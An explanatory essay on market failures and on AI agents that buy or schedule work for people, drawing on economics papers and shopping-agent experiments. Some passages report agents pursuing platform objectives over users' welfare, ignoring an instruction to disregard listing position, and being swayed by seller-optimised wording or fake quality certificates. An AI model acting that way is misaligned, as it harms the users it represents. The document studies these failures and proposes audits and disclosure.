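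Friedrich Hayek defended letting the rich buy first. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he argued that they pay for the early, expensive versions of things that later become cheap enough for everyone. HIV drugs followed this path. In 2000 a year of combination treatment cost more than $10,000, and in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered it for $350. Without patients in rich countries, companies might never have developed the drugs. But many people in Africa died before the price fell, and even at $350 most patients there needed donors to pay. Hayek's argument also works only for needs that rich and poor share. Hardly anyone with a high income gets sleeping sickness, so there are too few early buyers to pay for the research.

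Governments can change what is profitable without choosing the drugs themselves. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers tax credits and a period of exclusive sales to companies that develop drugs for rare diseases. Acemoglu and Linn cite evidence that deaths among people with such diseases then fell relative to others. They also cite Amy Finkelstein's finding that companies began more clinical trials of vaccines after policy changes made those vaccines more profitable.

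### Harm to people outside the sale

Even with equal incomes, buyers have little reason to count the harm their purchases do to strangers. Suppose a city has a million residents, each with a car. A cleaner exhaust costs $50 a year and prevents $200 worth of harm a year, spread evenly over everyone in the city. A driver who buys one pays $50 and gets back a fiftieth of a cent in cleaner air. Drivers can therefore all buy the dirtier exhaust, even though each would gain $150 a year if they all bought the cleaner one.

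Currie and Walker (2011), in *Traffic Congestion and Infant Health*, measured a harm of this kind. When highways in New Jersey and Pennsylvania introduced E-ZPass, an electronic toll system, cars no longer queued at toll plazas with their engines running. Among mothers living within two kilometres of a plaza, premature births fell by 10.8 per cent and low birth weights by 11.8 per cent, compared with mothers living somewhat further away. No single driver could have made a noticeable difference to those babies' health, and the toll included no compensation for their families.

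People can sometimes settle such problems among themselves. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a noisy bakery that compensates its few neighbours with free bread. A bakery that pollutes a whole city would have to bargain with everyone in it, so the essay leaves that case to government. It points out that even imperfect governments have cleaned up the air and water in almost all cities in rich countries. Pollution that crosses borders is harder to control, because no government has authority over all the polluters.

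Economists often favour a tax equal to the harm because it lets buyers and firms find the cheapest way to avoid the harm. Higher prices can also change what firms invent. In a study that Acemoglu and Linn cite, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins tracked the air conditioners Sears sold in the United States. From 1960 to 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, it became much more efficient while its cost changed little.

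### Market power and hidden quality

The monopoly bakery in the village raised its profits by baking less. When incomes are unequal, a monopolist can do even more harm. Suppose the medicine example had a third patient, who earns $10,000 and would pay $1,000 for a dose. Competing sellers would charge $500, and this patient would get one. A single seller who has to charge everyone the same price would make $1,000 in profit by selling two doses at $1,000 each, but $9,500 by selling one at $10,000. The third patient would then go without, despite being willing to pay twice what the dose costs to make.

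High profits normally attract competitors, who bring the price down. Market power lasts when something keeps them out. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals bought the US rights to Daraprim, an old drug for a parasitic infection, and raised the price from $13.50 to $750 a tablet. The drug had no patent protection, but rivals needed regulatory approval and samples of the drug for testing, and Turing restricted who could buy it. The first American generic won approval only in 2020, almost five years after the price increase.

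Governments create some market power deliberately. Patents let a company charge far more than its production costs, and without that profit fewer companies would pay for research. But the high price also keeps some patients from getting patented drugs.

If buyers cannot judge quality, paying more may not get them a better product. George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for “Lemons”* (1970), using second-hand cars, and the same reasoning applies to olive oil. Suppose pure oil costs $10 a bottle to make and buyers value it at $12, while diluted oil costs $4 and buyers value it at $5. If half the bottles are diluted and nobody can tell which, buyers will pay at most $8.50, the average value. Makers of pure oil lose money at that price and leave the market. Soon only diluted oil is left, although buyers would have paid enough for pure oil if they could have identified it.

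Brands, guarantees and reviews help with this problem, and so can a simple rule. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, inspection scores rose, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Diners had presumably already cared about clean kitchens, but the grades let them choose restaurants that had them.

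### What defenders of markets can claim

People who defend markets usually start with long-run growth. Average income per person worldwide has risen more than tenfold since 1820, according to the Maddison Project's historical estimates, and most of the countries that got rich did so with market economies. Those countries also built sewers, schools and public laboratories, so the increase isn't all due to markets.

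China offers a cleaner comparison because its farming changed quickly while much else stayed the same. Between 1978 and 1984 the government replaced collective farms with household plots and let households keep what they grew beyond a quota. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, Lin (1992) attributes about half of the growth in farm output over those years to this change.

Planners have also let people starve when there was food. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, estimate that 16.5 to 45 million people died in the Chinese countryside around 1960. Food production per head was too high to explain so many deaths had the food been shared equally. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per head. The state set grain quotas in advance, took a larger share from more productive regions, and didn't adjust when the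 harvest fell short. Sen's concept of entitlement fits this famine well, even though the peasants lost their food to a procurement office rather than to richer buyers.

The planners struggled partly because they lacked information. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* notes that a planner can estimate how many beds and refrigerators a country needs from its population, but not how many brakes, headlights and timing belts will wear out. Even Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, wrote in 1932 that planners needed the direct pressure of supply and demand. Soviet goods were also generally worse than foreign ones, and buyers who disliked them had few alternatives outside the black market.

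Many economists conclude that society should keep market prices and fix what they leave out. The most direct way to relieve poverty is to give poor people money. Egger and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, tested this in rural Kenya, where a charity gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The money amounted to over 15 per cent of the local economy and could easily have driven up prices, but they barely moved. Local businesses sold more, and even households that received nothing ended up better off.

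Cash would have worked less well in wartime Bengal, where little extra rice could get in. It would still have helped labourers compete with richer households for the available rice, but it would also have raised the price for anyone who didn't receive it. Sen credits social security, not high average incomes, with keeping famine out of rich countries. Unemployment benefits reach people as soon as they lose their wages, which is when the Bangladeshi labourers most needed help.

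Cash also lets the recipient choose how to spend it. The patient on $1,000 a year will pay a tenth of income for the medicine, so they would need an extra $4,000 before they would pay $500 for it. Giving away the dose costs only $500. The patient may prefer to spend the cash on food or rent, and a defender of cash can argue that the patient knows best what is urgent. That seems right for many goods, but less so for a vaccine, which also protects the neighbours, or for a drug whose value the patient can't judge.

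Other problems need rules such as pollution taxes, competition law and safety tests for medicines. One reader of *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* accepted the case for such rules but warned against trying to correct every side effect, since almost every transaction has some. His example was tariffs, which economists can justify in a few cases and politicians use in many more. Regulators are also open to the same incentives as everyone else. The main official behind the US approval of OxyContin later went to work for Purdue, the drug's maker.

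## When an AI buys on a person's behalf

In the proof of the first welfare theorem, each person picks the bundle she likes best from those she can afford. A buying agent makes that choice for her by scoring the affordable bundles and buying the highest-scoring one. The proof still works only if that bundle is also the best one for her.

### The proxy gap

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, writes the agent's score for a bundle z as U_d(z) and the person's welfare from it as W_h(z), where d stands for the delegate and h for the human. The gap between them is

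D(z) = U_d(z) − W_h(z),

with both measured on the same scale. A gap does no harm by itself. An agent that scores every bundle 0.1 too high still buys the best one. Trouble starts when it overrates some bundles more than others.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe three steps where a gap can arise. The person has to work out what she wants and convey it, and the system has to turn it into actions. Suppose the lawyer who sleeps badly asks an agent for "good coffee under $20 a bag". She may not have realised that coffee is what keeps her awake. If she has, she still hasn't asked for decaf. The agent may also take "good" to mean a high star rating.

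Longer instructions help only up to a point. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract, which can never cover every contingency. Developers fill the gaps by training the AI on feedback, which is noisy. For example, a customer might give a kettle five stars on the day it arrives, before knowing whether it will last.

The provider's interests are another source. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, split an agent's score into two parts, its estimate of the user's welfare and a term b for anything else it pursues, such as sales or time spent on a platform. With Û for the estimate, the gap becomes

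D = (Û − W_h) + b.

Better technology can shrink the first part. It won't shrink b, which the provider put there on purpose.

Some evidence suggests that the first part can be small. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), people described in their own words which roles they would like, and a language model turned the descriptions into numerical preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. But doing better than a stranger is a low standard for a shopping agent, since most people don't let strangers shop for them. Researchers can also measure directly what AI buying agents choose, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026)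 shows for travel bookings.

### Seventy loaves by mistake

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two distortions that follow from the gap between what the agent pursues and what the person wants. Even if prices stay the same, the agent may buy a worse basket of goods than the person would have bought with the same money. The agents' purchases may also change prices so that they no longer reflect what people want.

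Both appear in the village with two trades. Suppose tastes never shifted towards bread, so everyone likes bread and candles equally, and a person's welfare is the square root of the product of loaves and candles. Each person has $1 to spend, and a loaf and a candle cost $1 each, so the best basket is half a loaf and half a candle. This gives each person a welfare of 0.5 and the whole village a total of 50. Now everyone adopts the same buying agent, which spends 70 cents of each dollar on bread.

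| | Loaves | Candles | Price of a loaf | Price of a candle | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Villagers shop for themselves | 50 | 50 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 50 |
| Agents favour bread, first day | 50 | 50 | $1.40 | $0.60 | 50 |
| Agents favour bread, after people change trades | 70 | 30 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 45.8 |
| Half favour bread, half favour candles | 50 | 50 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 45.8 |

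The mistake wastes nothing on the first day, because the village has as many loaves and candles as before and the higher price of bread only moves income from candle makers to bakers. But prices are the same as they would be after a real change of taste, so some candle makers take up baking, until the village makes 70 loaves and 30 candles. Each villager then gets 0.7 of a loaf and 0.3 of a candle, and total welfare falls from 50 to 45.8, or about 8 per cent. Markets normally benefit people by responding quickly to spending, but here a quick response makes the loss arrive sooner.

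By then both prices are back at $1 and nothing looks wrong. But each villager would now trade bread for candles at more than two loaves per candle, while the market price is one loaf. An economist who inferred tastes from purchases would wrongly conclude that the villagers love bread.

Hadfield and Koh note that prices stay accurate if each buyer is too small to affect them and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. In the last row of the table, half the agents lean towards bread and half towards candles by the same amount. The village makes the right quantities, but each person still gets too much of one and too little of the other. Neighbours could fix this by swapping. When all the agents lean towards bread, everyone has too much of it, so there is nobody to swap with.

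If millions of people use a handful of models, their purchasing errors seem unlikely to be independent. An article in ProMarket argues that AI recommendations risk consolidating markets around established firms without clearly improving quality. A bias toward established firms would not average out, and a small roaster would lose customers who might have preferred its coffee.

### The welfare theorem with agents in it

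Perrier restates the first welfare theorem for an economy in which AI systems make some of the decisions. Two of the seven conditions are familiar: people take prices as given and choose what is best for them, and they always want a little more of something. The other five are additions, or spell out what the original theorem took for granted:

- Society settles whose welfare counts before trading starts. People always count, and an AI system counts only if society gives it that status. Perrier doesn't claim that any current system deserves it.
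- Any right or freedom that affects someone's welfare has a price, a fixed owner or legal protection.
- Each agent either has its user's welfare as its objective, or faces a charge for the gap that brings its purchases back into line.
- Nobody can alter another person's beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or answering to some rule.
- Prices or rules cover the origin and quality of what people buy, who is liable for it, and whether the AI involved does what its user wants.

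With these in place, the proof works as before. Costs still add up correctly when agents are included, because whatever the agents use appears in their users' budgets.

The condition on agents is very demanding, because a charge for the gap satisfies it only if the agent then buys a bundle its user would have ranked first. The theorem therefore nearly reduces to the claim that markets with buying agents work well if the agents buy the right things, so it is more useful as a checklist than as reassurance. Perrier also presents it partly as a diagnostic tool.

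Perrier's first proposition covers the case where the gap remains. The theorem then no longer guarantees efficiency, although the outcome could still be efficient, as with the agent that scores everything 0.1 too high. Perrier also limits how much one person can lose at given prices. Call the bundle the agent buys z† and the best one z#. The agent scored z† at least as high as z#, so

W_h(z#) − W_h(z†) ≤ D(z†) − D(z#).

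The loss is at most the amount by which the agent overrates its own pick, minus any amount by which it overrates the best basket. In the village, an agent that scores baskets by loaves^0.7 × candles^0.3 spends 70 cents of the dollar on bread. It scores that basket at 0.543 when the true score is 0.458, and it correctly scores the even basket, which is the best one, at 0.5. So the limit is 0.085, and the actual loss is 0.042. Perrier's simpler limit, twice the largest gap between the agent's score and the true score on any affordable basket, is about 0.35, which is too loose to be much use here.

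Perrier gives three examples of failure. The first is a purchasing agent with a faulty proxy, as in the village. The second is a firm that sells a cheap service while its software influences customers' attention and tastes, which the price doesn't reflect. In the third, AI makes fake evidence of quality cheap to produce. The hygiene grades in Los Angeles worked because inspectors had visited the kitchens. But if a seller of diluted olive oil can generate a convincing laboratory certificate, an agent that reads certificates can't tell the diluted oil from the pure, and both sell at the same price.

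One objection is that economists have long known about all three problems, as conflicts between principals and agents, side effects, and hidden quality. Perrier accepts this but replies that AI changes how common they are. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim, which a theorem can't settle.

### When an agent sets someone's hours

The proof counted leisure as a good, so an agent that decides how long someone works is choosing one of the goods she consumes. Zhang and colleagues ask how this affects income tax. In the standard model, a worker's income is her productivity times her hours, and the government sees only the income. It can still judge a small tax change fairly well if workers choose their own hours. A worker stops when one more hour's pay is just worth the effort, so working slightly less barely changes her welfare. The government can then concentrate on who pays the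 tax and how much it raises.

Suppose instead that an agent supplied by a delivery platform schedules a courier's week. She keeps $20 for her last hour but would have wanted at least $26 to work it. If a higher tax leads the agent to drop that hour, she is $6 better off before counting the tax itself. Another courier, whose agent is too cautious, would have worked the same hour for $14, so losing it leaves her $6 worse off. Tax records can show the same fall in income for both. Zhang and colleagues call such income "welfare-opaque" and construct pairs of economies with identical incomes and responses to tax in which the same reform affects welfare differently.

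In their formula, the best marginal tax rate at a given income is

(A − Bχ) / (A + B).

A is the value of the redistribution that a higher rate makes possible, and B measures how strongly people at that income reduce their earnings in response. χ is the welfare effect of one more dollar earned, giving most weight to the people who respond most. If A and B are equal and workers choose their own hours, χ is zero and the rate is 50 per cent. If the agents overwork people, so that earning the last dollar leaves them ten cents worse off, χ is −0.1 and the rate rises to 55 per cent. If the agents underwork people by the same margin, χ is 0.1 and the rate falls to 45 per cent. These figures hold A and B fixed, but a real reform would change them.

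Zhang and colleagues also had five language models recommend weekly hours for invented workers. Each option came with a score for the worker's wellbeing. When the prompt asked a model to act for the worker, it picked the top-scoring option in all 450 runs. Other prompts added that a labour platform favoured more completed work, and left the model to judge the balance. Claude still chose the top option in 711 of 720 runs. GPT-mini recommended longer hours in 196 of 720, and added almost seven hours a week on average for the lowest-paid worker. GLM more often recommended shorter hours, mainly for the best-paid worker. So a tax authority that knew the platform's instructions still couldn't tell whether they had lengthened or shortened people's hours, or which workers were affected.

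The recommendations were for imaginary workers, and real people might ignore them. The experiment still suggests that a conflicting objective matters more than a model's ability to follow a clear one.

### The case for delegation

The comparison so far has been with a person who always buys what is best for her, but few people do. In practice, the agent's purchase should be compared with the one she would have made without it. Suppose a villager who shops hungry spends 80 cents of every dollar on bread. Her welfare is 0.4, and the faulty agent would raise it to 0.458.

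Agents can also search more widely. A shopper who loses 8 per cent of her welfare to a lopsided basket breaks even if her agent finds everything about 8 per cent cheaper, and she also saves time. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that people who searched with a language model finished their tasks faster and with fewer queries, although relying on wrong answers was a concern. Hadfield and Koh expect easier search to increase competition between sellers, which would help even people who shop for themselves.

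Searching widely is less useful when an agent represents its user slightly wrongly in many respects. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. If enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates than by sending an imperfect clone to search an unlimited number. This probably matters a great deal when the agent is looking for a flat or a job, but little when it is buying printer paper.

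An agent might also help a person resist impulses. The lawyer could tell her agent at breakfast not to order coffee after noon. But an agent that learns from her past orders might order one at four anyway, so the benefit depends on whether it follows her plans or her habits. In *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States scenarios designed to trigger common errors, such as sticking with a bad plan because of money already spent. AI advice could slow down hasty decisions, but it could also supply a plausible reason for a bad one.

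Agents may bargain better too. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an AI delegate proposed trades that left some people better off and nobody worse off, though people's reluctance to use it limited the gains. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that you can get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for one than you are. A tenant who must move by Friday could use an agent that bargains as if there were no deadline. But if the landlord uses a similar agent, the two may fail to agree on a rent that both people would have accepted.

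### Designing an agent that sellers respond to

A seller who knows how an agent decides will set prices accordingly. In *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, Ichihashi and Smolin (2025) work out which decision rule is best for buyers once sellers do this.

In the paper's main example, scaled up to dollars, a product is worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer and costs the seller between $0 and $100 to make, with all values equally likely. The seller knows her own cost and the agent's rule, and sets a price. The buyer hears of the product only if the agent recommends it.

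If an AI agent follows the obvious rule and recommends anything worth more to the buyer than its price, a seller with a cost of $20 charges $60 and sells to the 40 per cent of buyers who value the product at $60 or more. Buyers do best if the agent recommends the product only when it is worth at least $100 less than four times its price. The agent then recommends it to everyone at $25 or less and to no one above $50. The same seller now charges $35 and sells to 60 per cent of buyers. Every seller who still trades charges $25 less than before, while those with costs above $50 drop out. Averaged over all costs and values, the buyer's gain doubles from $4.17 to $8.33, and the seller's profit falls from $8.33 to $4.17.

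The rule is designed to get some purchases wrong. At a price of $45 it rejects a product worth $75 to the buyer, and at $25 it recommends one worth $10. These losses are needed to make high prices unprofitable. A human shopper could hardly keep to such a rule, because she would buy something worth $75 if she saw it on sale for $45, but software can follow a rule fixed in advance. The agent's score is deliberately not the buyer's welfare on each purchase, and this difference leaves the buyer better off overall.

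An algorithm that knows the buyer better still needs a good rule for buying. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that a more precise algorithm raises the highest price sellers charge and may raise all their prices. The later paper adds that if sellers can tell buyers apart and charge them different prices, the best rule for buyers fully protects their average gain. Under the obvious rule, a seller who knew exactly what each buyer would pay could take all of that gain.

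The outcome depends heavily on who designs the agent. The rule that is best for sellers recommends the product so freely that buyers only break even on average. This rule is fully efficient here, because trade takes place whenever the product is worth more than it costs to make. The total gain rises from $12.50 to $16.67, and all of it goes to sellers.

### Liability, audits and disclosure

Perrier suggests closing the gap through liability, audits or disclosure of the reward model, the scoring system that developers use to train an agent.

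Liability works best for clear breaches, such as an agent that orders the wrong medicine or takes a secret commission. Each person in the village loses the equivalent of about 8 cents a day, or $30 a year. Nobody would sue over that, and anyone who did would have to prove what she would rather have bought. A million users suing together could claim $30 million, but they would need evidence of a pattern. Hadfield and Koh add that courts rarely hold people responsible for what they could not foresee or control, which includes much of what agents do. They also say that no system yet exists for registering agents so that a victim can find out who is responsible for one.

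Audits could supply the evidence. An auditor could ask a hundred villagers how they would divide a dollar and compare their answers with the agents' purchases. This would soon show that the agents spend 20 cents too much on bread, but individual errors that cancel out across villagers would be harder to catch. Auditors also have to judge an agent's rule as a whole, because an audit that checked one purchase at a time would find Ichihashi and Smolin's best agent incompetent and pass the obvious rule, which leaves buyers with half as much.

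Full audits ranked best in 35 of 42 scenarios in an illustrative comparison by Zhang and colleagues. That ranking mostly reflects their assumptions that an audit recovers 92 per cent of the loss from hidden objectives and that disclosure recovers only 30 per cent.

Disclosure is cheaper and probably weaker. In their own experiment, different models responded differently to the same instructions, so publishing an agent's instructions may not be enough. They suggest that providers also report how recommendations change with wages, taxes or messages from the platform. Publishing the rule an agent follows also affects sellers. In Ichihashi and Smolin's model, prices fall only because sellers know the rule, but if the rule rewards star ratings, sellers who know it will work to raise them.

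Zhang and colleagues also propose limits on the agents themselves, such as a right to override them and a ban on combining the user's interests with the platform's in one score. The ban directly addresses b, the part of the gap that better technology won't remove. Overrides help less with small errors, because a person would have to check every purchase to catch them, and the agent would then save little work.

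Even a perfectly faithful agent would serve only its user. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment, and distinguish it from social alignment, which covers the interests of everyone the system affects. In the city of a million drivers, the agent would buy the dirtier exhaust, just as its user would. A tax on dirty exhausts would change its choice at once, perhaps more reliably than it would change a driver's.

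## What AI buying agents choose in experiments

Researchers have begun to measure how well an agent's purchases match what its user wants. Most of the evidence comes from simulated shops, because few people yet let an AI system buy things for them.

### How much buying people delegate

A 2026 survey by Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, found that 31 per cent of consumers had tried a personal agent but only 8 per cent had let AI make a purchase for them (IT Masters Mag, *Cyber Week 2026*). NMI, a payments company, found that 11 per cent of 1,000 American adults had used AI to complete a transaction (The Green Sheet, *News From the Wire*). The 8 and 11 per cent include anyone who has done this even once, so agents probably account for a much smaller share of purchases.

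Nobody seems to have published what share of purchases AI agents make, but etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that automated agents have so far placed far fewer orders than people. Retail statistics can make the share seem large. On Cyber Monday 2026, AI services sent 91 per cent more visitors to American shopping sites than a year earlier, and Adobe, which tracks online sales, found that these visits led to a purchase 72 per cent more often than others. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out that Adobe counts clicks on links from AI services and does not publish what share of visits or revenue they bring. A person who clicks on such a link usually still does the buying. *KI-Shopping*, which also reports Adobe's figures, cites another analytics firm, Quantum Metric, which found that visitors from AI services bought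 less often than average in the five days before Cyber Monday. They made a purchase on 3.01 per cent of visits, compared with an average of 3.82 per cent.

Surveys disagree widely on whether people would let AI buy for them. Gartner (2026), a research company, surveyed 322 American consumers in January and found that at most 11 per cent would let AI make the purchase decision, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies. Croud (2026), a marketing agency, reported in July that 69 per cent were open to AI buying for them without explicit approval. Sampling error could shift Gartner's figure by three or four percentage points, which explains very little of the gap.

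The wording of the questions explains more of the difference between the Gartner and Croud results. Gartner reported each type of product separately, while Croud counted anyone who would allow an unapproved purchase in at least one category. If ten categories each appealed to a different 7 per cent of people, Croud's method would give 70 per cent and Gartner's would give 7 per cent for each category. Real answers overlap far more than that. The questions also differ in what the shopper gives up. Someone who lets an assistant reorder the same detergent every month has still chosen the detergent, even though she doesn't approve each order. In a survey by the payments company Adyen, described in Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Commerce Report* (2026), 51 per cent said they would let AI handle everything, including the final purchase, once they had set their preferences.

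Croud also has an interest in the answer because it sells services that help brands appear in AI recommendations. ConsumerAffairs notes that Croud's press release gave no detailed survey dates or margin of error. NMI could profit from payments by AI agents, yet it found that only 10 per cent of people would give AI full control over a purchase and that 45 per cent would not trust it to buy anything. The lower figures seem the better guide to how many people would let AI choose for them, and they are closer to what people report having done.

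Current AI shopping services mostly leave the final decision to the customer. According to ConsumerAffairs, Amazon's assistant can buy an item automatically once the price falls to a level the customer has set, and the customer has 24 hours to cancel. Target asks shoppers to confirm each purchase. But 31 per cent of people in Gartner's survey would let AI narrow down their options for household supplies, and an assistant that cuts eight products to two has already done most of the choosing. Experiments on what agents pick are therefore relevant even to many shoppers who place their own orders.

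### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES to test what AI agents pick (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). The shop covers eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page shows eight real Amazon listings from one category, in two rows of four. An AI model looks at a screenshot of the page and puts one product in the cart. Under the standard prompt, the model is shopping for someone who wants, for example, a good stapler but has given no particular requirements, so it should pick what would suit a typical person.

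Models differed a lot in what they picked. When only the products' positions changed between trials, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit in 45 per cent of the fitness watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25 per cent. Some staplers, including those from Amazon Basics and Arrow, never sold.

These figures measure the models' default choices, because the prompt gave no preferences to follow. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models they tested almost never got it wrong. Defaults still matter because many real requests are hardly more detailed than "a good fitness watch". If everyone who made such a request switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4, sales of the Fitbit would nearly double without any change in what people wanted.

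Some choices are mistakes whatever the user prefers. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. In another, one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 per cent of trials. Neither error harms the buyer much. Missing a 1 per cent discount on a $20 stapler costs 20 cents, and the models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger. Sellers have more reason to worry, because a small price cut or improvement in quality may not win the sale.

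### What moves the agents

To find out what drives the choices, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version they shuffled the positions, altered prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They assigned tags and positions at random, so differences in product quality cannot explain the effect of either.

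They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices among several options. The model gives each product a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

chance of picking product j = e^(score of j) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all eight products.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted score is roughly

score = position + tags − 1.62 × ln(price) + 4.91 × rating + 0.42 × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal.

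For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.22 to a product's score, and doubling the price subtracts 1.12. So it would pick a $40 stapler in the top row slightly more often than the same stapler at $20 directly below it. For GPT-4.1, the top row offsets a price increase of about 90 per cent, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 17 per cent.

The models also tend to pick from different columns. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 11 per cent, because it tends to pick from the middle of the top row. This does buyers no harm when the products are identical, but a position effect that outweighs a doubling of the price can't reflect anyone's preferences.

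Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference to their position bias. Of the study's results, this is the closest to disobedience, because the prompt stated what the user wanted and the agents did something else. The bias also persisted when they received a plain text list, so it doesn't come from how they read the screenshot. When another prompt told them to ignore position and prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained.

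Tags and ratings had large effects too. The table shows how often each agent would pick a product after a single change, if it picked the product 10 per cent of the time before. The figures for the price cut follow from the fitted scores.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
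| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10 per cent lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The agents are slightly less likely to choose a product that is advertised and much more likely to choose one with the shop's own endorsement tag. Relying on the tag would be sensible if shops gave it only to good products, but it also gives the shop a great deal of control over what sells. A seller gains far more from the tag than from a 10 per cent price cut, although only the price cut is certain to help the buyer. Overall, the agents responded to price much as human shoppers did in earlier research.

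Sellers can also rewrite their listings to suit the agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model revise one product's description to appeal more to the buying agent, without inventing features. They compared 200 choices before the change with 200 after. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points.

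Whether this is bad for buyers depends on what the new text contains. A description that adds a true and useful fact may help the agent choose better. If the description only uses wording the model tends to choose, money goes to a seller who has not improved the offer, and other sellers learn to spend on wording too.

Updating a model can have a similar effect on sales. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales in the mock shop moved between products, and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A manufacturer who saw only the orders would think that tastes had changed, as the candle makers in the village did when they took up baking because of the agents' mistake.

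### Newer models and other tests

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In a later version of the study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that position effects varied between models and that agents avoided sponsored products and favoured those the shop endorsed.

Other work suggests that position matters less than ACES implied. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that, on average, models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. Most were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which also tested older models, the agent picked the first option in 56.3 per cent of nearly 15,000 trials, rising to about 65 per cent when the listings gave it little other basis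 for choosing. Position did not distort its response to price. This fits the idea that position is mainly a tie-breaker.

People also have a position bias, often a stronger one. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models over 7,000 shopping sessions with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank put them off less. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of a list, but every model with this bias showed less of it in its final choice when it reasoned more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports a weaker position bias in most models than in people. Using an agent that reasons carefully may therefore make a shopper's choices depend less on position than if she browsed herself.

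Persuasive wording seems harder for some models to ignore. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of a sales message as the price difference that would cancel it out. When GPT-4o chose between headphones, an appeal to authority was worth 19.8 per cent of the price, while a hint of scarcity was worth 1.6 per cent. GPT-4o could evidently compare prices, because when two products were identical except that one cost 10 per cent more, it chose the more expensive one only 1 per cent of the time.

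These results don't show how well the purchases would have served a particular person. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that a model's choice of product doesn't measure what the user gains from it. Measuring that gain requires a customer with known preferences.

### A market where agents deal with agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) created such customers for a simulated market run by Microsoft researchers. Its larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. AI agents represent both sides. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

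Each customer wants certain items and certain extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas that costs $11 on average, and a table outdoors. She gains $12 if her agent pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating. If it finds the same dish for $9 at a restaurant without any, she loses $9.

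When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. With an ordinary keyword search, customers gained noticeably less, but the leading models still did better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching meal without checking the extras. These agents had their customers' requirements and could mostly act on them, so much of the loss came from failing to find the right business.

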